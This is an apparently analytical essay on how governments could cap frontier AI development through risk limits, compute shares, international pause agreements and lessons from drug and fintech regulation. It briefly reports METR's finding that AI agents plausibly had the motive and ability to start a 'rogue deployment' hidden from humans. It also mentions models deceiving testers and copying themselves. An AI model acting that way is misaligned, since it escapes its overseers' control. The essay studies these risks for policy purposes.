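Regulators can also lower the risk by changing the shares over time. In the main scenario, a company could start with more than a third of its computing power in safety research and reduce the share to 5 percent by the middle of the capability scale. This would lower the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent with practically no delay, while fixed shares with the same loss to customers would leave it at 58 percent. Starting high helps because early research protects more of the takeoff, and customers lose less when models are weaker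 and computing power is scarcer. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent, the same approach would reduce it to 14 percent.

The computing power could come from capability research instead of from customers. Gan calculates that this is the better choice if capability research uses more than about 64 percent of the total. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 imply that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the share for research might be below 64 percent, but it suggests that a regulator should look at capability research first.

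### Whether anyone can measure a monthly risk

To enforce a risk cap, the AI Futures Project would give several outside groups the same access that a company's employees have. Each group would estimate the company's risk over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of the estimates.

The way assessors' estimates are combined could decide whether a company passes. If three assessors put the risk at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent a month, the mean is 3.7 percent, which fails a 1 percent cap, but the median is 1 percent, which just passes. Such wide disagreement is quite likely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports that they disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. They disagreed more about dangers such as misaligned AI, where there are no historical frequencies to anchor an estimate, than about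 dangers such as cybercrime, where there are.

Assessors would also have to agree on what they were estimating. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single probability of extinction is informative only if its period, assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear. The AI Futures Project admits that an AI takeover has no obvious starting point. If assessors counted only events that killed more than a billion people, the government might lose the power to intervene before such an event occurred. An earlier endpoint, such as the moment when a chief executive could no longer switch off a data centre, would give the government more time to act, but the estimate would no longer measure extinction risk.

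It would take a long time to discover from experience that an assessor was wrong. Someone who reported a risk of 0.5 percent a month when it was 5 percent would still have a 54 percent chance of seeing a year pass without a catastrophe. The companies would also press for lower estimates. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this pressure and warns that a government could use subjective assessments to punish a company it disliked.

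The most substantial trial so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge. This shows that outsiders can learn important things about a company's risks. But the AI Futures Project points out that METR made no quantitative estimates, which a risk cap would require.

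METR's access was also voluntary. A reader replying to the AI Futures Project observes that a company can cooperate while the findings do it little harm, then withdraw when an audit might restrict its training. Another reader notes that bank examiners have a legal right to enter.

It is also hard to convert evidence about a model into a probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved how far tests of a model's capabilities can inform decisions about risk, and how to include the results in broader risk models. A test might show that an AI can copy itself to another computer, but not how likely it is to try.

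For now, assessors are probably better at noticing that a company has become more dangerous, or that its precautions are worse than a competitor's, than at distinguishing a monthly risk of 1 percent from one of 3 percent. A regulator could act on these comparisons without claiming to know the exact risk.

### Measuring safety productivity

Measuring how much safety research lowers the hazard is harder still, because it requires an estimate of the hazard before and after the research. The available figures tend to measure effort rather than any reduction in the hazard. For example, Gan cites Anthropic's estimate, based on rough labels, that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety in one week of 2026.

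Regulators could start with failures that researchers can count. Suppose a new training method halves the number of times a model deceives its testers. Regulators could then apply the same method to the next, stronger model and see whether it still works. If it cut deceptions by only a quarter, that would suggest early safety knowledge becomes outdated, in which case learning first might not achieve both low risk and a short delay. Even if the method kept working, regulators could not infer safety productivity from the result, because halving observed deceptions might reduce the chance of catastrophe by much more than half, or hardly at all.

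## Rules when rivals keep developing

A limit on one developer can push dangerous work to another. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of releasing an engineered virus, and a government closes five of them. The total risk falls from about 1 percent a year to about 0.5 percent. But if the work moves to five laboratories abroad that are each three times as likely to release a virus, the total rises to about 2 percent.

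AI development can move even more easily, because competitors often have similar systems already. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, Anthropic noted that the flaw behind the order could already be reproduced in rival systems. Fudan University reports that Anthropic thinks a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated pause.

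### Why both sides race

In the simplest racing model, two countries each decide whether to pause or advance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which survival is worth 1 to each country and control of AI is worth another 4. The countries share control equally if they make the same choice, but a country that advances alone takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

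| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5 each | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| A advances | A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | 1.0 each |

If both countries pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country gets more by advancing whatever its rival does, so both advance and each gets 1.0.

Greater danger would change this, but not enough to stop the race. If both countries advancing carried more than about a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, a country whose rival advanced would do better to stay paused. But it would still prefer to be the one that advanced while its rival paused.

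### How long a leader can wait

A leader that stops usually has more time before its rival catches up than its lead suggests. Suppose the leader is 100 capability points ahead. Each month, the follower gains 2.5 points from its own research and closes another 10 percent of the remaining gap by copying. While both advance at 12.5 points a month, the follower is eight months behind. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it takes about 16 months to catch up.

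In Gan's main scenario the follower is six months behind, gets 81 percent of its initial progress from copying and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. The lead and the catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, whose estimate also set the 12-month deadline in Gan's earlier model. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, are less optimistic and think a US pause might gain only about six months (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

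The table gives Gan's estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe, which some people might survive. All the pauses include safety research.

| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| Leader pauses alone, at the best time | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

An agreement to pause helps mainly by letting the leading country wait longer. With an 18-month takeoff, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, only slightly lower than the 29 percent when the leader pauses alone. But a leader that pauses alone must resume development after about a year or be overtaken.

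With a 36-month takeoff, most of the risk remaining after a three-year mutual pause comes from the follower, whose safety research is slower. If the follower matched the leader's safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 10.3 to 1.5 percent.

All these figures depend on the strong assumption that the first country to complete the takeoff ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening to stop it. If the follower instead completes its own takeoff, the chance of catastrophe in the 18-month scenario is 79 percent with a 24-month mutual pause and 94 percent if only the leader pauses.

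### Why agreements get harder to keep

Companies keep adding computing power during a pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that secretly restarts on the first day needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it restarts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The gap in capability is the same in each case, but after two years the leader has less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond.

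Inspections can deter cheating without catching every cheat. In the example, a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, while one that is caught in time gets 1.0, because its rival restarts too. A 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to reduce the average to 2.5, the same as the country would get by keeping the agreement. But as the available time shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep the same chance of success, which costs more. With the cost Gan assumes, inspections stop being worthwhile after 18.9 months, so the agreement would fail before the end of either of the longer pauses in the table.

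Halving the cost of inspections would extend the agreement to 31.8 months. A two-month delay in responding would shorten it to 10.9 months, and so would computing power that doubled every three months instead of every six. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and the countries would have no reason to sign. If both countries committed to the same amount of verified safety research, the agreement would become more valuable to them and last 25.5 months.

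Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the leader, but the leader would still finish first after restarting on schedule in month 36. An agreement could therefore last longer if governments cared only about who finished first.

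It could also be weaker than the example suggests. If governments believed the scenario's estimate of an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would at first prefer to stay paused even if a rival cheated. Its threat to restart would not be credible until safety research had made a race less dangerous. In that case, the agreement would work only from about month 6 to month 10.

### Two plans for an international limit

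The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes further. It proposes that governments build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They would then use it to halt frontier development until they had good reason to think it safe, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement to do this.

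| | Plan A | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | AI capability, under a ceiling that both countries raise together. They pause at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s | Training that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, and research that leads towards superintelligence |
| Who verifies it | US and Chinese auditors, who inspect each other's data centres | A coalition led by the US and China, using inspectors and intelligence agencies |
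| What happens to those who break or reject it | The rival disables the defector's chips and destroys its data centres | Sanctions may apply to reluctant countries, and the coalition suppresses dangerous projects |

Scott Alexander, who contributed to Plan A, explains the inspections in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them to data centres that both could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Each country would still regulate its own companies.

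Each side would place its data centres within the other's reach, to make cheating unattractive. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, with chips that stop working unless the rival keeps sending encrypted permission. In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says destroying the new data centres should return both countries roughly to where they were before the deal.

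MIRI's agreement would be much stricter about new models, limiting training to about a quarter of the computing power that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, released in January 2025. Companies could keep running existing AI, but they would need approval and monitoring for any training above 10²² calculations. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. Sanctions might persuade a small country to comply, but would be less likely to stop the United States or China.

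*AI breakout time* points out that a higher limit on AI capabilities also leaves inspectors less time to catch someone who breaks it, because more capable models speed up research. This is a good argument for MIRI's aim of stopping before AI can automate its own development. But AI already does a growing share of that work, so governments may not have long to act.

Limits on chips could also fail if someone discovered how to build a dangerous AI on modest hardware. MIRI's draft would restrict research that might lead to such a discovery, whereas Plan A would publish new methods and restrict their use. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement wants to ban the spread of such ideas. Kokotajlo replies that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

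*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules for AI data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that many of the systems Plan A needs don't exist, and that by the project's own account much of the core work has not begun or is behind schedule. Governments could still build these systems, but Plan A allows only about three years to go from prototypes to worldwide enforcement.

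Political agreement may be harder still. Semafor compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Plan A gives something like its proposal a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does.

### Do states already have a duty to act?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI that might cause extinction. They consider the precautionary principle a general principle of international law, so it would bind states without a new treaty. They combine it with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. On this view, scientific disagreement about the danger does not excuse government inaction.

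The argument depends on a principle whose legal scope is disputed, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. Recent treaties don't help it much either. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention was the first binding treaty on the risks of AI, but it doesn't specifically address extinction. The omission may mean that a general duty is needed to fill the gap, or that governments have not accepted one. China has also never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty protecting the right to life.

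Even if the duty exists, it doesn't specify whether a state must ban AI, cap it or merely test it. A government could argue that it protects its people best by winning the race. The legal argument might help diplomats start negotiations, but it can't replace an agreement with specific limits and inspections.

### What restraint could cost

A country that slows down may lose influence over how everyone uses the technology. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules, and should not squander their advantage in computing power. The AI Futures Project replies that a US slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms. The United States could speed up again if China was about to overtake it. Racing might not preserve the lead, since US companies can't yet protect their models from theft by another state.

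An agreement might also help a dictatorship gain power. Forethought says that under Plan A, the US share of the world's computing power would fall from 80 to 35 percent by 2040, while China's would rise from 8 to 20 percent. If the deal then collapsed, China would have a better chance of winning the race, which might lead to a single global dictator. Forethought still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship. Racing could also concentrate power, by giving a few chief executives or a president control of the strongest AI.

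Governments could abuse their enforcement powers. Inspectors might steal secrets, and officials might favour some companies. The AI Futures Project thinks limits on computing power allow less favouritism than judgements about risk, because they apply equally to every company and violations are easier to prove. Such limits don't stop a rival's inspectors from spying. Scher and colleagues accept that inspections could leak sensitive information. Gan's estimates don't account for this, so real agreements might fail sooner than estimated.

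The most serious objection is that a pause could make a later race much faster. Under Plan A, computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes the takeoff about five times as fast. A takeoff that would have lasted a year might take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, or less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Gan assumes that computing power has a smaller effect, but the takeoff would still shrink to about five weeks in 2033 or four days in 2040.

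Plan A proposes destroying the extra data centres if the deal fails. Forethought doubts that a government would do this, and even a few days of hesitation could be too long. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return, so it might prefer to keep them and race.

Forethought leans towards freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly, because a government can add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy ones it had already paid for. In Gan's model, growing computing power shortens the time to respond, so a freeze would also make an agreement easier to keep. The drawbacks are that secret projects could steal better software more easily than chips, and that the resulting AIs might reason in ways people can't read.

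### What one country can do alone

Some domestic rules reduce the danger even if a rival keeps racing, while others make it worse. The table gives Gan's estimates for an 18-month takeoff in which only the leader follows a rule.

| Leader's rule | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if the follower carries on |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with safety research | 29% | 94% |
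| Compute floors, with 5% for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| 25% for safety, taken from customers' share | 57% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with all computing power serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| Lag on research models | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

A risk ceiling and a lag on research models lower the risk from the leader's own AI, but they also slow the leader near the end, which gives the follower time to develop equally dangerous models. If the first country to finish ends the danger, either rule is worse than no rule. Shifting computing power from customers to safety is much easier to defend, because it doesn't slow the leader's capability research.

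Staying ahead doesn't guarantee safety. In Gan's model, a leader could put 25 percent of its computing power into safety and only 0.85 percent into capability research, and still finish just before the follower caught up. But the takeoff would last 47 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 67 percent, with nearly all of the risk coming from the follower.

A worldwide halt has little lasting value if rivals ignore it. Scher and colleagues think even an agreement between the United States and China would probably delay development by only a couple of years unless it also bound everyone else. A mutual threat to destroy data centres is useless if only one side has put its data centres where the other can attack them.

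Rules on pathogen research can lose less of their effect when rivals don't adopt them. Better ventilation in a laboratory protects people from an accident there whatever other countries do, provided the work doesn't move somewhere with weaker safeguards.

A country can also pause for longer if it makes its AI harder to copy. If better security halved the rate of copying, the leader in Gan's model could pause for 15 months instead of 12, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 29 to 18 percent. But the leader benefits when its rival copies its safety research. If the follower carries on after the leader finishes, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 94 percent when the follower adopts none of what the leader learns about safety, and 47 percent when it adopts half.

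## Limits already in use for medicines, finance and AI

Governments already limit how widely some products can be used, and relax the limits as evidence comes in. They have done this longest with medicines, where a company may give a new drug to more people only after showing how it affected the first few.

### Drug trials

In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because the evidence for its safety was poor. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, about 5,000 of them in West Germany. The United States had 17 known cases, but would have had about 16,000 at West Germany's rate. Some of the 17 mothers had taken samples that the manufacturer gave doctors to try on patients, which US law then allowed. Congress tightened the law in 1962, and companies now usually take a new drug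 through three phases of trials before they can sell it.

| Phase | People taking part | What the company must show to go further | Chance of seeing a side effect that strikes 1 person in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | People tolerate the drug, and at what dose | 2 to 10% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Signs that it works, with acceptable side effects | 26% with 300 people |
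| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Benefits that outweigh the risks | 26 to 95% |

The last column assumes that everyone in the trial takes the drug. The early phases are unlikely to detect rare harms, but they expose so few people that even a common and severe harm would hurt only a small number.

Several bodies can stop a drug trial. The company must send the FDA its laboratory results and its plan 30 days before the first dose, and the FDA can forbid the trial then or halt it later. The ethics committee that approved the trial can also suspend it. In many large trials, an independent committee watches the results as they arrive and advises whether to continue. The company often doesn't know which patients are taking the drug and which a placebo, so for a while the committee knows more about the drug's effects than the company does. In AI, the companies know more about their systems than the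 regulators do.

The speed of dosing matters within a trial phase too. In London in 2006, researchers gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers, a few minutes apart. Although the dose was a five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated, all six men suffered organ failure. They all survived. If the staff had waited a day after the first injection, they would have harmed one man instead of six. European regulators now advise such a wait.

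Some of a drug's risks may be discovered only after it is approved. Merck had been selling the painkiller Vioxx for five years when a trial testing it for a different use showed in 2004 that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew the drug, but the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that it had already caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

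Delaying a drug's approval can also kill people. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and approvals came sooner. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the earlier access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took away at most about 56,000. So the slower reviews had been doing more harm than good. But the FDA sped up by hiring reviewers and kept every trial phase, so the estimate doesn't show how much testing a company could safely skip.

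### A sandbox for financial products

In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened a regulatory sandbox, where selected firms test new financial products on real customers under relaxed rules. A test usually lasts three to six months. The firm may serve only a limited number of customers and do only what the FCA has agreed to, with safeguards designed for that test. To go beyond those limits, it needs ordinary permission.

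The sandbox resembles an adaptive limit, but it is voluntary, and participants get relief from other rules in return. That relief can make a developer less responsive to bad news, as subsidies can.

In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues (2024) estimated that entering the FCA's sandbox led firms to raise 15 percent more capital. They could not rule out that the increase came simply from investors treating admission as a stamp of approval. When Thomas Hellmann and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the sandbox's effects and allowed them to vary, the overall effect on fundraising was no longer statistically significant.

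In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), the law professor Hilary Allen reviewed ten years of experience with sandboxes and found little evidence that the innovations helped anyone but the firms themselves. Cornelli and colleagues had already cautioned that their own results did not show that sandboxes make society better off.

Allen also argues that sandboxes turn regulators into "cheerleaders and sponsors". A regulator picks a firm, helps it design its test and becomes partly responsible for its success. The regulator gets most of its information about the product from the firm, so it may start to see the risks as the firm does. It may also be reluctant to share bad news with other regulators. The firms that join are a skewed sample, because firms that already comply with the law don't need a sandbox, and firms that think the law doesn't apply to them stay away.

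Allen's best evidence is law professor Doug Sarro's study of Canadian sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. Regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities, or after customers had suffered enough harm to attract publicity. That is a bad sign for regulators who hope to learn about an unfamiliar danger in time. The pattern doesn't prove that sponsorship was the cause, since regulators without sandboxes also miss new risks.

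Running a sandbox properly also takes substantial resources. Allen cites a 2019 UN-backed report in which almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. The report concluded that regulators could answer most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without live testing. Allen also doubts that AI is useful enough to justify a sandbox, but this argument is less convincing now because it rests largely on the errors of 2024 models.

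### AI rules at the end of 2026

AI laws mostly require companies to describe and report their risks. None of those in the table limits how capable a model may be.

| Rule | Does it set a hard limit? | Does it adjust with evidence? | Does the regulator get its own information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU sandboxes | Only on tests inside the sandbox | Yes, test by test | Yes, about firms that join |
| EU threshold of 10²⁵ calculations | No, but the European Commission can restrict or recall a model | The Commission can change the threshold | Yes, it can demand documents and test models |
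| California's SB 53 | No | Officials recommend updates to its definitions | Mostly reports from companies |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | A new state office will review the field each year | Mostly reports from companies |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training above a tenth of that level. The EU threshold triggers scrutiny rather than a ban, but it gives the regulator some evidence of its own. The Commission has had the power to enforce the developers' duties since August 2026.

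The Act originally gave each member state until August 2, 2026 to have at least one AI sandbox running. The authority in charge can suspend a test if a serious risk can't be reduced. Firms that follow the authority's guidance in good faith avoid fines but still have to pay for any harm they cause to others.

The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. These duties cover uses such as hiring and lending, not the training of the most powerful models. The Commission had proposed the delay because technical standards weren't ready. Under an adaptive limit, by contrast, a regulator would loosen a rule because it had learned that the technology was safer.

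California's law has applied since January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they put lives in imminent danger, and send summaries of the risks from models it uses internally to the state. But the company writes the framework itself, and if it weakens the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation, so a single fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

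New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that ban and resembles California's law, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours.

Congress is considering bills on frontier AI but has not passed any limits. The federal government came closest to imposing one in June 2026, when the Commerce Department issued an order against Anthropic that *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) calls a "White House shutdown". The order shows that a government can quickly stop a company's models, but it bound only one company, and by November Anthropic was releasing new models again.

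Britain has less formal power than either. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in British law, including the lack of a statutory right of access to models and of a power to stop them.

### A company's promise to pause

Where the law sets no limit, a company can set its own. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic wrote, as quoted by PC Gamer, that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards weren't ready.

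The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop them. These protections were a manageable burden, but pausing would have been a far greater one. The company replaced its promise to pause on February 24, 2026, after 29 months in which it had never had to pause.

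Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason against pausing alone that is familiar from the racing models. If one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The leader in Gan's model can pause alone because its rival is well behind, but a company with close competitors is much less able to do so.

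Anthropic also found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available before the studies finish.

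This is a difficulty for any adaptive limit on AI, but it is a poor argument for dropping one, because a regulator in doubt can leave the cap where it is. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure, and it retreated because of its competitors rather than its uncertainty.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promised to delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, or if every competitor with such a model had strong safety measures and Anthropic's own were worse. Neither promise applies when careless competitors will soon have such a model, which is when the public would most want a limit. Anthropic also decides for itself whether these conditions are met.

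In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will weaken their own promises. But they note that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and that the threat of a costly pause gave the company a reason not to admit it had reached a threshold. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they welcome its new risk reports, though Anthropic mostly assesses itself.

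Others are harsher. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. In a later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think it shouldn't count, because people rushing to release a product will find reasons to make an exception. That seems right to me, and it applies to governments too. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it.

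Then on November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models after all, so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Pausing may therefore cost a company less than it fears, although investors may only have concluded that the unreleased model was very good.

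A pause on general release doesn't by itself stop a company from training stronger models or using them in its own research. A company can also end a pause it adopted in an essay by publishing another one. Anthropic revised its new policy four times between February and July.

### What METR saw

Someone also has to decide when a developer has reached a threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's 2026 policy is AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which the company put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

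The two versions don't strictly contradict each other, but only readers of the private one would have known how close the judgement was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but also finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May METR (2026) had criticised an earlier risk report for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

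Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR then did its own investigation at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews, examined internal data on tests, computing power and the use of AI, and took no payment.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of test scores produced an estimate of 1.9 times, but this ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

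Those figures don't settle whether the threshold has been met, because it counts only the acceleration caused by AI. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone makes it 1.8 times as fast, just short of the threshold. The same calculation gives 1.24 and 2.6 at the ends of METR's range. METR also compared the present with 2024 and 2025, while the threshold's baseline is 2018 to 2024.

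An outsider can't settle the question from the public report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the redacted material includes the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. That analysis may be the most useful part for a regulator deciding how long it has to act. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

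Five days later Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. In the safety document for its newest released model, dated the day before, the company said it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But outsiders learned of the decision only when the company chose to announce it.

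Members of a British parliamentary committee asked for the full METR report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, 2026, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy could justify not publishing the evidence but didn't justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

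Drug companies have long been able to keep their manufacturing methods secret from competitors but not from the FDA, which also receives the results for individual patients. METR, which evaluates AI models, relied on voluntary access and had no power to act on what it found. A regulator with a legal right to the same evidence could raise or lower a cap without making the evidence public.

### When a mistake would end the experiment

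Of these cases, medicine has the strongest record, but the drugs TGN1412 and Vioxx harmed only the people who took them, and the customers of a failed financial firm can receive compensation.

An error rate that is tolerable for medicines could be disastrous for a technology that might kill everyone. If a regulator wrongly approves one product in 50 on average, and makes 50 independent decisions, it has a 64 percent chance of making at least one such mistake. With medicines, that might mean a harmful drug is sold and then recalled. None of these regulators has had to apply a limit where a single serious mistake would cause human extinction.

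## Building the capacity to regulate before deciding how strictly

A government that doesn't know how strict a limit should be can still get ready to impose one. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy restrictions on AI for now, but quickly build up the information, expertise and legal authority they would need to regulate it later. The argument rests on four assumptions:

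- AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution might arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what risks and benefits it will bring, or how best to manage them.
- Governments will inevitably have to oversee it to some degree, because it will have military uses.
- Building institutions that can do this well takes years.

Winter and Bullock dropped a fifth assumption from an earlier preview, that the benefits would probably outweigh the risks. The argument is better without it, because someone who expects the risks to be greater has at least as much reason to want a competent regulator. The essay still leans towards permitting new technologies, on the grounds that past ones have usually done more good than harm. But if a technology had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it, so this history is weak evidence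 about the risk of extinction.

Most of the proposed measures would give governments more information. Companies would report sensitive test results confidentially to an agency and publish less sensitive ones. Auditors would later check the companies' work. The law would protect employees who reported a serious danger even if their company had done nothing illegal. Governments would also test models themselves, hire more AI specialists and keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies. They would help companies protect their models from theft, since delaying a model's release achieves little if a foreign power already has a copy.

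### Rules designed to change

Adaptive regulation means writing rules so that regulators can revise them as they learn. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends it as the default for new technologies, because regulators know little at first and the technology keeps changing. The adaptive limit is one example, and a legislature can also write reporting or testing rules this way.

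The simplest method is a scheduled review. If an agency reviews a rule once a year, an average of six months passes before it considers new evidence. A trigger set in advance can work faster. For instance, a law could require outside audits as soon as an AI system passes a certain test, without another vote.

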